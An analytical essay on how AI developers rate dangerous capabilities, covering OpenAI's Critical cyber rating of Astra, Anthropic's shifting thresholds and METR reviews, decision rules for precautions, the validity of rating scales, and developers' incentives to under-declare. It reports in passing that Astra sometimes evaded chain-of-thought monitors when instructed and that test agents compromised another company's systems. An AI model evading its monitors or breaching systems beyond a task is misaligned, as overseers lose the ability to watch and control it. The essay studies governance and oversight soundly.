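On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The company had concluded this the night before, after several days of strong test results. It had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. In Lührmann and colleagues' terms, Astra was "High, upper bound".

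OpenAI's framework allows for such a stage. The company sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached a level. An internal group then makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, and can order "deep dives" such as assessments by outside experts. The framework also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

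For a Critical model, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 no such standard existed. In August 2026 OpenAI paused only the internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and continued the work that did. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and testing.

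Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to commit to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that many Astra workloads were still paused, as was the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. Monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covered. If the monitors detected a likely breach of an important security boundary, the company expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

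The total delay overstates the effect of the "cannot rule out" rating, though. AI agents running one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests had earlier compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says Astra was not involved, but the company paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks afterwards. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release was late partly because of that pause and partly because OpenAI took extra time over safety.

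On 1 September the company confirmed the Critical rating, four days after restarting the large training run under new safety requirements. OpenAI published several kinds of evidence:

- **A public benchmark.** Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.
- **A fresh benchmark.** Astra might have seen the public answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and along the way it found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.
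- **Expert assessment.** Working with experts on a hardened browser, Astra built an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. On a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra could do dangerous things, but weaker evidence that it met the exact wording of the threshold, one half of which requires working attacks "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". The announcement describes one browser, one operating system and one JavaScript engine. Somebody had to judge, probably correctly, that a model that could break these could break many others, and no benchmark score can determine how many systems count as "many".

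OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with restrictions on its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised tasks, but also better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When researchers told it to evade those monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI still rated the model Critical at release, but went ahead because it believed that its safeguards reduced the risk enough.

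Outside evidence came three months later from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It reported on 1 December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. The network was hardened, and the institute had not planted a way in, so both Astra models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

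The test took place with the models' safeguards off, no active defenders on the network, and extra starting access that the models got through a setup error. Turning the safeguards off is appropriate in a capability test. The missing defenders and extra access matter more, because they made the target easier to attack than a well-run company's network. The institute's conclusion that the result supports the Critical rating for both models seems fair, particularly for the half of the threshold about carrying out whole attacks on hardened targets. But the test doesn't establish how often Astra would succeed against an actively defended network.

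### Anthropic's ambiguous cases

OpenAI settled Astra's level in less than a month. Anthropic has been unsure about biological weapons for much longer, and calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing a test is much easier than making a weapon in a laboratory, so the results don't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because the case for low risk had become too weak. More than nine months later, despite a large effort that included a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

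Better tests would narrow the zone, but slowly. A trial in which people attempt real laboratory work takes months, and the company may have released a stronger model by the time the results arrive.

A company can also leave the zone by changing the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological or chemical weapon used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's August risk report stated that its models may give such groups significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the new wording, but a reader should know that whether the models meet the threshold depends on it.

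Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a number, which makes the difficulty easier to see. Under version 3.4 of the policy, effective 8 July 2026, one way to meet the threshold is for the company to "observe or expect" twice the baseline rate of AI progress, plausibly in large part because of automation. The baseline is progress without much help from AI. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would fit two years' progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

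In August the company reported publicly that AI had sped up its research a lot, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a private version of the report in which the company was less certain. Its central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

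In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) separately estimated the acceleration, also at about double.

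Anthropic announced on 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned share offering, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Version 3.4 allows this because it requires only an expectation. Someone who remembered only that the threshold was "a doubling of progress" could easily think the company had measured one.

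Counting expectations is useful because strong security takes a long time to build, and a company that waits until it has measured a doubling may start too late. But if the company expects a future model to double the pace, it isn't obvious whether any existing model is "highly capable", the policy's term for a model that crosses this threshold. This matters because the policy requires outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a highly capable model. The company could avoid the confusion by recording "observed" and "expected" as separate findings, with a date for the forecast so that people can check it later.

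### How likely is likely enough?

A developer in any of these positions has to act before it knows whether the model is dangerous. If it wrongly treats the model as dangerous, it delays a useful product or pays for safeguards nobody needs, but if it wrongly treats the model as safe, people may get hurt.

Call the cost of wrongly rating a model too high C_over, and the cost of wrongly rating it too low C_under. Let p be the probability that the model is really over the line, and suppose that correct ratings cost nothing extra. Treating the model as over the line has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_over, because the effort is wasted only if the model was really below it. Treating it as under the line has an expected cost of p × C_under. Caution is cheaper when

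p × C_under > (1 − p) × C_over

which rearranges to

p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

If a missed danger is 9 times as bad as a needless precaution, a developer should treat a model as over the threshold once it puts the chance of that at 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent, even though it thinks the model is probably under. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the cut-off would be 50 per cent, and if a missed danger were 99 times as bad, it would be 1 per cent.

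The formula also links the width of an interval to how bad each kind of error is. Lührmann and colleagues' warning appears at a probability of about 16 per cent, which would be the right point to act if missing a case were about five times as bad as a false alarm. An evaluator who considers a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm should use an 80 per cent interval, which leaves 10 per cent on each side.

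If the estimate of 1.97 for Anthropic's research threshold had a standard error of 0.3, a number invented for this example, the chance that the true factor was above 2 would be 46 per cent. If the best estimate were really 1.7, with the same standard error, the chance would still be 16 per cent. "Not yet by a factor of 2" may have fairly described the company's best guess, but it would have been a poor reason to delay a precaution that should start when the chance reaches 10 per cent.

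Nobody knows these numbers well. OpenAI didn't give a probability in August, and "cannot rule out" could mean 5 per cent or 60. People also disagree about how bad each error is, partly because most false alarms hurt the developer while most missed dangers hurt strangers. But the formula can still be used in reverse, to work out how a developer's decision weighs the two errors. If a developer does nothing despite thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that its model is over the line, it is acting as if a missed danger were less than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Many people would find that hard to accept if the danger were an attack on a country's hospitals.

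The formula also assumes that models above the threshold differ in kind from those below it. If capability is continuous, a model slightly above the threshold is hardly more dangerous than one slightly below it, so failing to detect that it has crossed does little harm. The developer should then worry less about the exact chance that the model is over the threshold and more about the chance that it is far over. A 30 per cent chance of being barely over could be less alarming than a 5 per cent chance of being far over.

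### Recording the rating and the precaution separately

Different precautions have different costs, so they have different lines. Here are three, with invented costs and benefits in the same units:

| Precaution | Cost if the model was under the line | Harm prevented if it was over | Take it above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor everything the model does | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Limit access to vetted testers | 10 | 90 | 10% |
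| Stop all training | 60 | 90 | 40% |

If there is a 20 per cent chance that the model is over the threshold, the developer should monitor it and limit access, but should not stop all training. A single level can't express this, because a developer that rates the model Critical may have to stop training unnecessarily, and one that rates it High may skip the monitoring. OpenAI's decisions in August looked more like the table. It monitored every use of Astra as an agent and stopped some work while the official rating was still undecided. Its framework encourages this, since staff are supposed to start on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, before any formal decision.

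Keeping two records is therefore better. The first is the rating, which should state the level the evidence best supports and how likely the next level is. The second should state which precautions the developer took and why. For Astra on 7 August, these might have been "High, with a 40 per cent chance of Critical" and "all agent use monitored, non-compliant work paused". The 40 per cent is made up, but OpenAI could have published a real figure or at least a range.

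Mixing the two makes the ratings misleading. Suppose a cautious company labels a model Critical whenever it sees a 10 per cent chance that the label is true. A researcher who counts its Critical models a few years later will badly overestimate how many were that capable. ASL-3 has this problem if people read it as a description of the model, because Anthropic switched it on when it could no longer rule the danger out, without having confirmed it.

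Separate records also allow people to check the company's judgement, which they can't do if it says only that it "cannot rule out" that a model is over a line. If the company has given ten models a 20 per cent chance of being over a line, about two should turn out to be over it. If six are, the company was too confident that its models were under the line.

Botswana met every condition for democracy except a change of power, but Przeworski and colleagues rated it a dictatorship because they thought it worse to call a dictatorship a democracy than the reverse. Anyone who used their rating also accepted that preference, though a government deciding whether to send election observers might have weighed the two errors quite differently. If they had recorded which conditions Botswana met, each user could have decided how to classify it.

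### Fixed lists or written arguments?

Anthropic has responded to uncertain thresholds by relying less on them. Its older policy set the required safeguards in advance and committed the company to pausing if they weren't in place, a commitment Semafor called a "binary trigger". Since February 2026, the policy has instead recommended that a developer whose models reach a threshold make a "strong argument" that the models won't make a particular catastrophe significantly more likely.

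That argument can change as models do. According to the policy, an early argument about the risk that a company's own AI sabotages its work will probably be fairly simple and rest mostly on what the model can't do. Later versions would need monitoring, restrictions on the model's access, and evidence that it has no tendency to deceive. Once AI automates research, the argument would also have to address the possibility that AI systems had manipulated its evidence. A list written in 2023 would probably have gotten some of this wrong.

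The old levels were also partly undefined. GovAI notes that Anthropic never clearly defined its ASL-4 standards. OpenAI's Critical level also lacked specified safeguards, and called for stopping until someone had specified them. A strict commitment to meet an unwritten standard is hard to keep or check. GovAI adds that the threat of a pause gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, which could mislead the public about the risk.

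The critics also have a strong case. An outsider can check whether a company has a particular control, but two honest people can read the same argument and disagree about whether it is "strong". The policy doesn't specify how strong the argument must be, so the difficulty of drawing a line has moved from the model's capability to the quality of the argument about it. The policy acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. Anthropic decides whether its own assessment is adequate, and GovAI worries that the company will be "grading its own homework".

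The change also raises a question of trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that it broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions, and described the new policy's main design principle as flexibility. A company under commercial pressure can use flexibility to act sensibly or to do less. Anthropic now recommends the strong argument for the whole industry but doesn't promise to meet that standard itself regardless of what its competitors do. It does promise to keep its existing ASL-3 protections and, if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, to delay development until it has a strong argument.

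METR's reviews offer some early evidence on whether written arguments work well. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models, and METR found problems with the survey's sample size, its questions and their framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

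Both sides can cite this. METR could find the faults only because Anthropic had written down its reasoning, rather than just stating that the model was below the threshold. But under the current policy, the company still makes the decision, even if a reviewer publishes an opinion that its argument is inadequate and recommends changes. If the company had instead missed an item on a fixed list, it would at least have broken its own rules.

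The August report supports Anthropic's side better. METR and the company disagreed about whether the July models might have crossed a threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. Under a binary trigger, whether the company had to stop could have depended on the small gap between 1.97 and 2. With a written argument, they could discuss the risk itself.

A policy could use both methods. A company that crossed the threshold would have a fixed time to make its argument and persuade a reviewer it didn't choose. The threshold should be low enough that a small error in setting it wouldn't matter much. If the company failed to persuade the reviewer, a short list of safeguards written in advance would apply until it produced a better argument. These safeguards might well be crude and expensive, but the company could avoid them by making a good case, and would no longer gain anything from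 making a vague one.

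## How can one check that a scale measures what it claims to?

A measure has *validity* if its scores reflect the concept it is meant to capture. If the levels of an autonomy scale mostly measured how clever a model is, a threshold at level 4 would be of little use, even if the developer published its reasons for it and let an outside reviewer settle every borderline case. Agreement between raters isn't enough to establish validity, so researchers look for other evidence.

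### Content, agreement and prediction

A scale has *content validity* if its indicators cover all the important parts of a concept and nothing outside it. The index of democratisation by the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen measures only how strongly parties compete in elections and how many people vote. It uses election statistics, so it depends less on opinion than most indices do, but it does not record whether the government controls the courts or the press. During Hugo Chávez's presidency of Venezuela, from 1999 to 2013, the country's score on the index rose considerably, while V-Dem, Freedom House and Polity all recorded a decline.

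Evaluators check a scale's content mostly by argument. Breustedt (2020), in *Improving the Measurement Validity of Quantitative Empirical Assessments of Democracy*, explains that experts compare the indicators with the definition, and that there is no numerical standard for how close the match has to be. Suppose an evaluator defines autonomy as acting without a person directing or approving the steps. A scale that covers only approval leaves out direction, and a question about the model's exam results doesn't belong in it.

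*Convergent validity* means that different measures of the same thing agree. Across all countries and years from 1972 to 2018, the correlations between Vanhanen's index, Polity, Freedom House and V-Dem's electoral index range from 0.82 to 0.92, where 1 would be perfect. But the indices disagree about some important cases. Between 2010 and 2018, Hungary's score fell sharply on V-Dem and Freedom House, stayed at the maximum on Polity, and rose slightly on Vanhanen's index. Anyone studying how elected leaders weaken democracy will care more about Hungary than about the many countries on which the indices agree.

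A measure should also give different results from measures of other things, and Breustedt calls checking this discriminant validation. If a scale of AI autonomy correlated at 0.6 with another autonomy scale and at 0.9 with a test of coding skill, it would probably be measuring coding skill.

*Predictive validity* means that scores forecast what they should. For example, presidents who lose elections should be more likely to leave office in countries that score high on electoral democracy than in countries that score low. If they aren't, either the scores or the theory behind the forecast is wrong, and it may be hard to tell which. The clearest test compares scores with a separately measured outcome that everyone accepts as a gold standard, but Breustedt notes that democracy researchers rarely have one.

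Breustedt treats these checks as different kinds of evidence for validity, none of which is sufficient alone. So do Adcock and Collier, who described the steps from a concept to its scores. *Strategies of Validation*, a practical guide that uses V-Dem's corruption data as its example, also recommends combining several approaches.

### Highly correlated, but not interchangeable

Casper and Tufis (2003), in *Correlation Versus Interchangeability*, tested whether researchers could safely swap one democracy index for another. They applied an existing model of what makes countries democratise to more than 120 countries between 1951 and 1992. They then checked whether its findings held when they changed the index (Polity, Freedom House or Vanhanen's), the period, or the countries' level of development. Some findings held, but most did not, even though the indices were highly correlated. Casper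 and Tufis think this partly explains why debates about democracy have gone unresolved for so long.

*Does the Choice of Democracy Measure Matter?* (2013) similarly found that the choice between Freedom House and Polity greatly affected which factors were statistically significant and how much they explained.

Newer data show the same pattern. In regressions on nearly 130 countries from 1973 to 2017, average income predicts democracy as scored by V-Dem, Freedom House or Vanhanen, but not as scored by Polity. Years of schooling predict it only on Vanhanen's index. When the regressions cover only the years up to 1995, the four indices give nearly the same results. Most of the disagreement comes from later years, and by 2015 the correlations between the indices ranged from 0.76 to 0.95.

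Counting significant results exaggerates the problem a little. An effect can be just significant with one index and just short of significance with another, although the two estimates are almost identical. But a high correlation really does leave a lot of room for different results. Suppose two indices have a correlation of r with each other, and income has a correlation of a with the first. Income's correlation with the second can then be anywhere in the range

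ar ± √((1 − a²)(1 − r²))

If two indices correlate at 0.9 and income correlates with one of them at 0.3, its correlation with the other can be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.69. The extremes are unlikely in practice, but income could still be positively related to one index and negatively related to the other. Many regressions also control for the previous year's score, so they mostly explain yearly changes, on which the indices agree less than they do on long-run averages.

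The correlation also depends on which cases the evaluator includes. For example, two autonomy scales might both put 50 simple chatbots at level 1 and spread 50 agents evenly over levels 3, 4 and 5, with no relation between an agent's level on one scale and its level on the other. If the evaluator treats the levels as numbers, the overall correlation is 0.87, although the scales agree about agents no better than chance. It therefore helps to report agreement separately for the cases that people find hard to classify.

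*Rival Strategies of Validation* (Seawright and Collier, 2014) suggests the more demanding standard that equivalent measures should lead to similar conclusions about causes. The analogous test for AI levels is whether the same systems would get the strongest safeguards under both scales. If they wouldn't, the scales aren't interchangeable, however highly they correlate.

### An index that contains the outcome

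Countries near the middle of Polity's scale, which political scientists call *anocracies*, seemed to have more civil wars than either democracies or harsh autocracies. In data on 152 countries from 1816 to 1992, this was true even of regimes that had had time to settle after a change. A plausible explanation is that people in these countries are free enough to organise a rebellion but can't get what they want by voting.

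In *The Effect of Political Regime on Civil War*, Vreeland (2008) looked at how countries get a middling score on the Polity index. Two of the index's components, both about political participation, include a "factional" category. Polity's documentation describes politics in this category as "intense, hostile, and frequently violent" and mentions civil war as an extreme form of it. A country could therefore get a middling score partly because it was having a civil war. When Vreeland removed these two components, middling regimes no longer had significantly more civil wars.

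Using each country's score from the year before the war doesn't fully solve this problem. Factions often fight for some time before the violence is bad enough for researchers to record a civil war, and the earlier fighting can already have moved the score towards the middle.

A measure with this fault can still be useful for forecasting. One model identified countries heading for political instability two years ahead with more than 80 per cent accuracy, and its most powerful predictor was a set of categories built from Polity's components. These categories partly record existing conflict, which may not matter to a government deciding where to send mediators. But it is a problem for anyone trying to find out whether partial democracy causes war, because the forecasts could be accurate even if partial democracy has no such effect.

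*Democracy, Democratization, and Civil War* reports that critics have challenged most of the main findings in this field, often because of how researchers combined or collected the data. It recommends using V-Dem's separate indicators to find out which features of a regime matter.

An autonomy scale could have the same fault. Suppose a company has 100 agents, 50 at level 2 and 50 at level 3, and 10 per cent of each group cause some harm during the year. Autonomy makes no difference to harm in this example. But the company also has a rule that any agent that causes harm goes up a level, because the incident showed that it was "more autonomous than expected". At the end of the year the company counts its agents:

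| Level after the rule | Agents | Agents that caused harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 100% |

The levels now appear to predict harm extremely well, but only because the company used the harm to assign them.

Cihon and colleagues count impact as part of autonomy, but by impact they mean what an application could do, not whether it has done damage, so the overlap is milder than in the invented company. Still, if a researcher combined all five attributes into one score and found that "more autonomous" applications caused more damage, part of the reason might be that applications with more access can do more damage. The researcher could avoid this by using only the oversight attributes in the score and treating access as a separate variable. Setting the levels before anyone knows about the incidents also helps.

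### Anthropic's ratings of agents in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest published attempt to rate the autonomy of AI agents in real use. It randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other businesses use to build products on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running code or sending a message. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and the researchers then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores.

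Anthropic deliberately kept the scoring instructions loose, with no rigid criteria for each level, so that Claude could use its general judgement to account for things the researchers hadn't anticipated. A risk score of 1 meant that an action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and a 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions, and high autonomy meant that it was operating independently. Anthropic accepts that, as a result, comparisons between actions are more meaningful than any single score.

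This looseness causes a problem with content validity. Routine checks on whether a system was working averaged 8.0 for autonomy and automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6, while retrieving patients' medical records for a user got only 3.2. Nobody is likely to be watching when an agent sends a reminder, so a high score makes sense if autonomy means the absence of a person. But the agent may be doing exactly what somebody told it to do, so a low score would make sense if autonomy means acting without instructions. The scale seems to mix a lack of supervision with a lack of direction, and a reader can't tell how much each contributed to the scores.

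The averages can also hide rare dangers. If nine actions in a group score 1 for risk and one scores 10, the group averages 1.9, which makes it look safer than a group of ten actions that all score 2.

Privacy rules made validation difficult by preventing the researchers from reading the customers' data, so they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could. On the separate question of whether a person was involved in each action, Claude was nearly always right when it answered no, but it sometimes found a person where there was none. For example, a transcript can contain customers' messages because the agent is moderating them, not because anyone is steering it.

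Claude's errors therefore mostly overstate human involvement, so Anthropic treats its estimates as upper bounds. Claude found some human involvement in 73 per cent of tool calls. If, hypothetically, it was wrong in a tenth of those cases, the true share would be about 66 per cent. Knowing the direction of the error is useful, but the main text of the study gives no comparable figures for the scores from 1 to 10, so it is hard to know how closely a person would agree with those scores.

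Claude also gave both scores after reading the same context. If an alarming action makes an agent seem more independent, risk and autonomy scores will rise together for the same reason that middling regimes and civil wars were correlated in Polity. Some high scores may also come from tests. Code for stealing access keys, disguised as ordinary development work, averaged 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic believes many such cases were security evaluations, but it couldn't reliably distinguish these from real use.

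Anthropic could also follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. By this indicator, experienced users gave the agent more autonomy. But they also interrupted it more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users, which on its own suggests less autonomy.

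Two indicators that move in opposite directions are normally a bad sign for a scale. Anthropic plausibly interprets the pattern as experienced users no longer checking every action in advance and instead watching for trouble. But harder tasks could also explain the extra interruptions, and Claude Code's default settings push new users towards approving every action. Someone who averaged the two indicators could find no change in autonomy and miss a large change in how people supervise the agent.

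The study couldn't test whether scores from the public API predict what happens later in a session, because Anthropic had no reliable way to link separate requests from the same session. An evaluator could run this test in Claude Code by having Claude score the first ten actions of each session, then checking whether a high score predicts a longer time before the user next approves or corrects something.

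### Forty-two minutes and nearly five hours

The study also measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question, or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. Anthropic compared a figure of about 42 minutes with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours.

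METR's five hours and Anthropic's 42 minutes measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that people were using about a seventh of the autonomy the model could handle. METR's figure is the time a human would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures difficulty, and the model might finish such a task in 20 minutes. Anthropic's figure measures elapsed time. If the company made the model 2.5 times as fast, as it has done with one version of Claude Opus 4.6, the same work would take about 17 minutes, although nobody would be supervising it any more closely.

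The settings differ too. In METR's tests, no user can interrupt the model, and failure has no real consequences. In Claude Code, people choose the tasks, many of which are small, and both the user and the model can stop the work.

Anthropic acknowledges that the two numbers are not directly comparable, but still thinks its evidence as a whole suggests that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The gap between 42 minutes and five hours can't support that conclusion, because if Claude does five hours of human work in 40 minutes, its most ambitious users may already be working at its limit. Anthropic's internal data are better evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These figures don't show how much more autonomy Claude could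 have handled.

Both time figures date from early 2026 and are now old. By December 2026, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. That average measures how much people use the tool, so we can't tell from it whether the tool now works for longer without stopping.

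### Changing access while the model stays the same

Evaluators of AI systems can keep an agent's model fixed, as Feng and colleagues did in describing their five levels, change only its access, and see which scores rise. Political scientists can't run the very similar experiment of giving a free press to half the world's countries at random.

Systems A and C suit such an experiment because they have the same model and the same approvals, but A has access to one folder and C to a company's servers. An evaluator could give both the same 200 tasks, with dummy servers for C. Every task should need only the one folder, so that C has no reason to use its extra access. Raters would then read a description of the setup and a log of the work, and assign each run a level of autonomy. No rater should see both systems' runs of the same task.

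If the scale measures how far a system acts without direction or approval, A and C should get about the same ratings. Since the levels are ordinal, it is better to compare the share of runs at level 2 or above than the average level. The evaluator should also decide in advance how large a difference would be unacceptable, say 15 percentage points. Here are three possible results, treating the ratings as independent:

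| Ratings of each system | A at level 2 or above | C at level 2 or above | Difference, with 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30% | 32% | 2 points (−7 to 11) | passes |
| 200 | 30% | 55% | 25 points (16 to 34) | fails |
| 20 | 30% | 30% | 0 points (−28 to 28) | too few ratings to tell |

The result in the middle row would count against the scale, because it would mean raters were treating access as autonomy. The bottom row shows a problem with small tests, which can easily find no significant difference even when a large one exists.

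A scale's ratings must also change when the thing it measures changes, since a scale that put every system at level 1 would pass the first test perfectly. The evaluator should therefore run A again with the same model and folder but without the approvals. If the ratings hardly rise, the scale does not detect what it is supposed to measure.

A scale of power should give the opposite result on the first test, with C at a higher level than A. An evaluator who hasn't decided whether a scale measures autonomy or power can't say which result would count against it.

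The logs also give evaluators something close to a gold standard, which democracy researchers lack. After the raters have assigned their levels, the evaluator can run the same systems on new tasks and count how many actions go ahead without approval. The share should be larger for systems at level 3 than for those at level 2. This count doesn't depend on the raters' opinions, though it can't detect careless approvals.

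Predicting real harm is much harder, because serious incidents are rare. Suppose agents at level 4 cause one serious incident per 10,000 sessions and agents at level 2 cause one per 20,000. After 240,000 sessions at each level, the evaluator would expect 24 incidents at level 4 and 12 at level 2, a difference only about twice its standard error. Evaluators can collect failures much faster with dummy servers, but then they have to show that the agents that fail in the test are also the ones that cause harm in real use.

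## What happens when a rating has consequences for the rated?

A published rating can change the country or company it describes, and it is often meant to. If a government reforms its courts to get a better score, the rating has done some good. But the government may instead find out which questions the raters ask and change only what affects those answers. The score rises either way, so a valid scale can become less valid once the governments or companies being rated care about their scores.

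### Ratings that changed laws

Some of the best evidence that ratings change policy comes from *Politics by Number* (Kelley and Simmons, 2015). Kelley and Simmons studied the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking, which sorts countries into tiers by how hard their governments try to stop it. A country in the lowest tier can lose some American aid, and countries close to that tier go on a watch list as a warning.

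The report covered only some countries at first and added others over the years, so Kelley and Simmons could compare countries already in it with countries that weren't. They estimated how likely a country without a law against trafficking was to pass one in a given year, allowing for other differences between countries. Countries in the report were more likely to make trafficking a crime, and so were countries on the watch list.

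The State Department didn't choose the countries at random, so some of those governments might have passed a law anyway. Passing a law is also much easier than catching traffickers. The study is good evidence that ratings can change laws, but it doesn't show that fewer people were trafficked.

Raters can also have their own reasons to adjust a rating. Reuters reported in 2015 that the US State Department's trafficking analysts had disagreed with its diplomats over the ratings of 17 countries that year and won only three of the disputes.

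### The rise and fall of Doing Business

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report measured how easy regulations made it to run a company in each country, for example by counting the steps, days and fees needed to register one. Its ranking eventually covered 190 economies, and governments took it seriously. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered his government to raise Russia from 120th place to 20th by 2018. Russia was 28th in the last edition, published in 2019. India climbed from 142nd to 63rd in five years.

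*The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) examines why governments cared so much about their rankings. One reason was the effect on investors. In an experiment, a country's ranking affected how professional investors saw it as a place to invest.

Some of the reforms surely helped businesses, but a country could also rise without becoming a much better place to run one. The Bank collected data for a standard imaginary company in each country's largest city, or in the two largest cities if the country had more than 100 million people. India could therefore climb by making changes that affected only Delhi and Mumbai. The Bank's figures also described how long a procedure should take for a company that followed the rules. *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) compared these figures with what companies reported and found almost no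 correlation.

The scandal that ended the ranking was about the raters. In June 2020 people inside the Bank reported irregularities in the data. The Bank paused the next edition, and its review found improper changes to four countries' data:

| Country | Edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 62 | 63 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 16 | 16 |
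| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 34 | 28 |

The Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the firm found that while staff were preparing the 2018 edition, the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital and expected China to play an important part. A draft showed China falling from 78th to 85th. After pressure from senior leaders, staff changed some of the answers about starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes, and China stayed at 78th. The changes added less than one point out of 100 to China's score, which was enough to recover seven places because so many countries had nearly the same score.

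WilmerHale attributed part of the pressure to Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive. Georgieva denied wrongdoing, and the board of the International Monetary Fund, which she led by then, found that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role.

The Bank had also been selling advice on business regulations to governments, including Saudi Arabia's. A panel of outside economists called it a conflict of interest to score countries while taking money to coach them on their scores. The Bank ended *Doing Business* in September 2021.

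The World Bank needed something from China while rating it, which was enough for China to keep its place without its government having to falsify anything. AI developers that rate their own models have a more direct conflict of interest, since the rater and the rated are the same company.

### Why a developer might not declare a level

Suppose that declaring a higher level would cost a developer K, in safeguards and delay. If it keeps quiet, there is a probability q that outsiders find out, which would cost it L in fines, lost customers and embarrassment. A developer that considers only its own costs will declare the level if

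K < q × L

If K is 100, L is 300 and q is 20 per cent, the developer's expected loss is 60 if it keeps quiet and 100 if it declares, so it keeps quiet. Declaring becomes the better choice if the loss from declaring falls below 60 or the chance of being found out rises above one third.

Staff can keep quiet without lying. They can stop looking for better prompts once a model has scored comfortably below the threshold, or interpret an ambiguous threshold in the way that suits them. The formula exaggerates how selfishly people at AI companies behave, since many of them care a lot about safety, but it describes the pressure on them fairly well.

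According to GovAI, Anthropic gave this incentive as one justification for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Its main justification was that a company that slows down alone falls behind less careful competitors. In the formula, dropping the promise to pause reduced K.

Critics reply that this also removes much of the point of declaring a level. If nothing expensive follows, a declaration is easy to make but protects fewer people. GovAI thinks dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to everybody else, because it would have cost the company so much. People wouldn't react the same way to a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model anyway.

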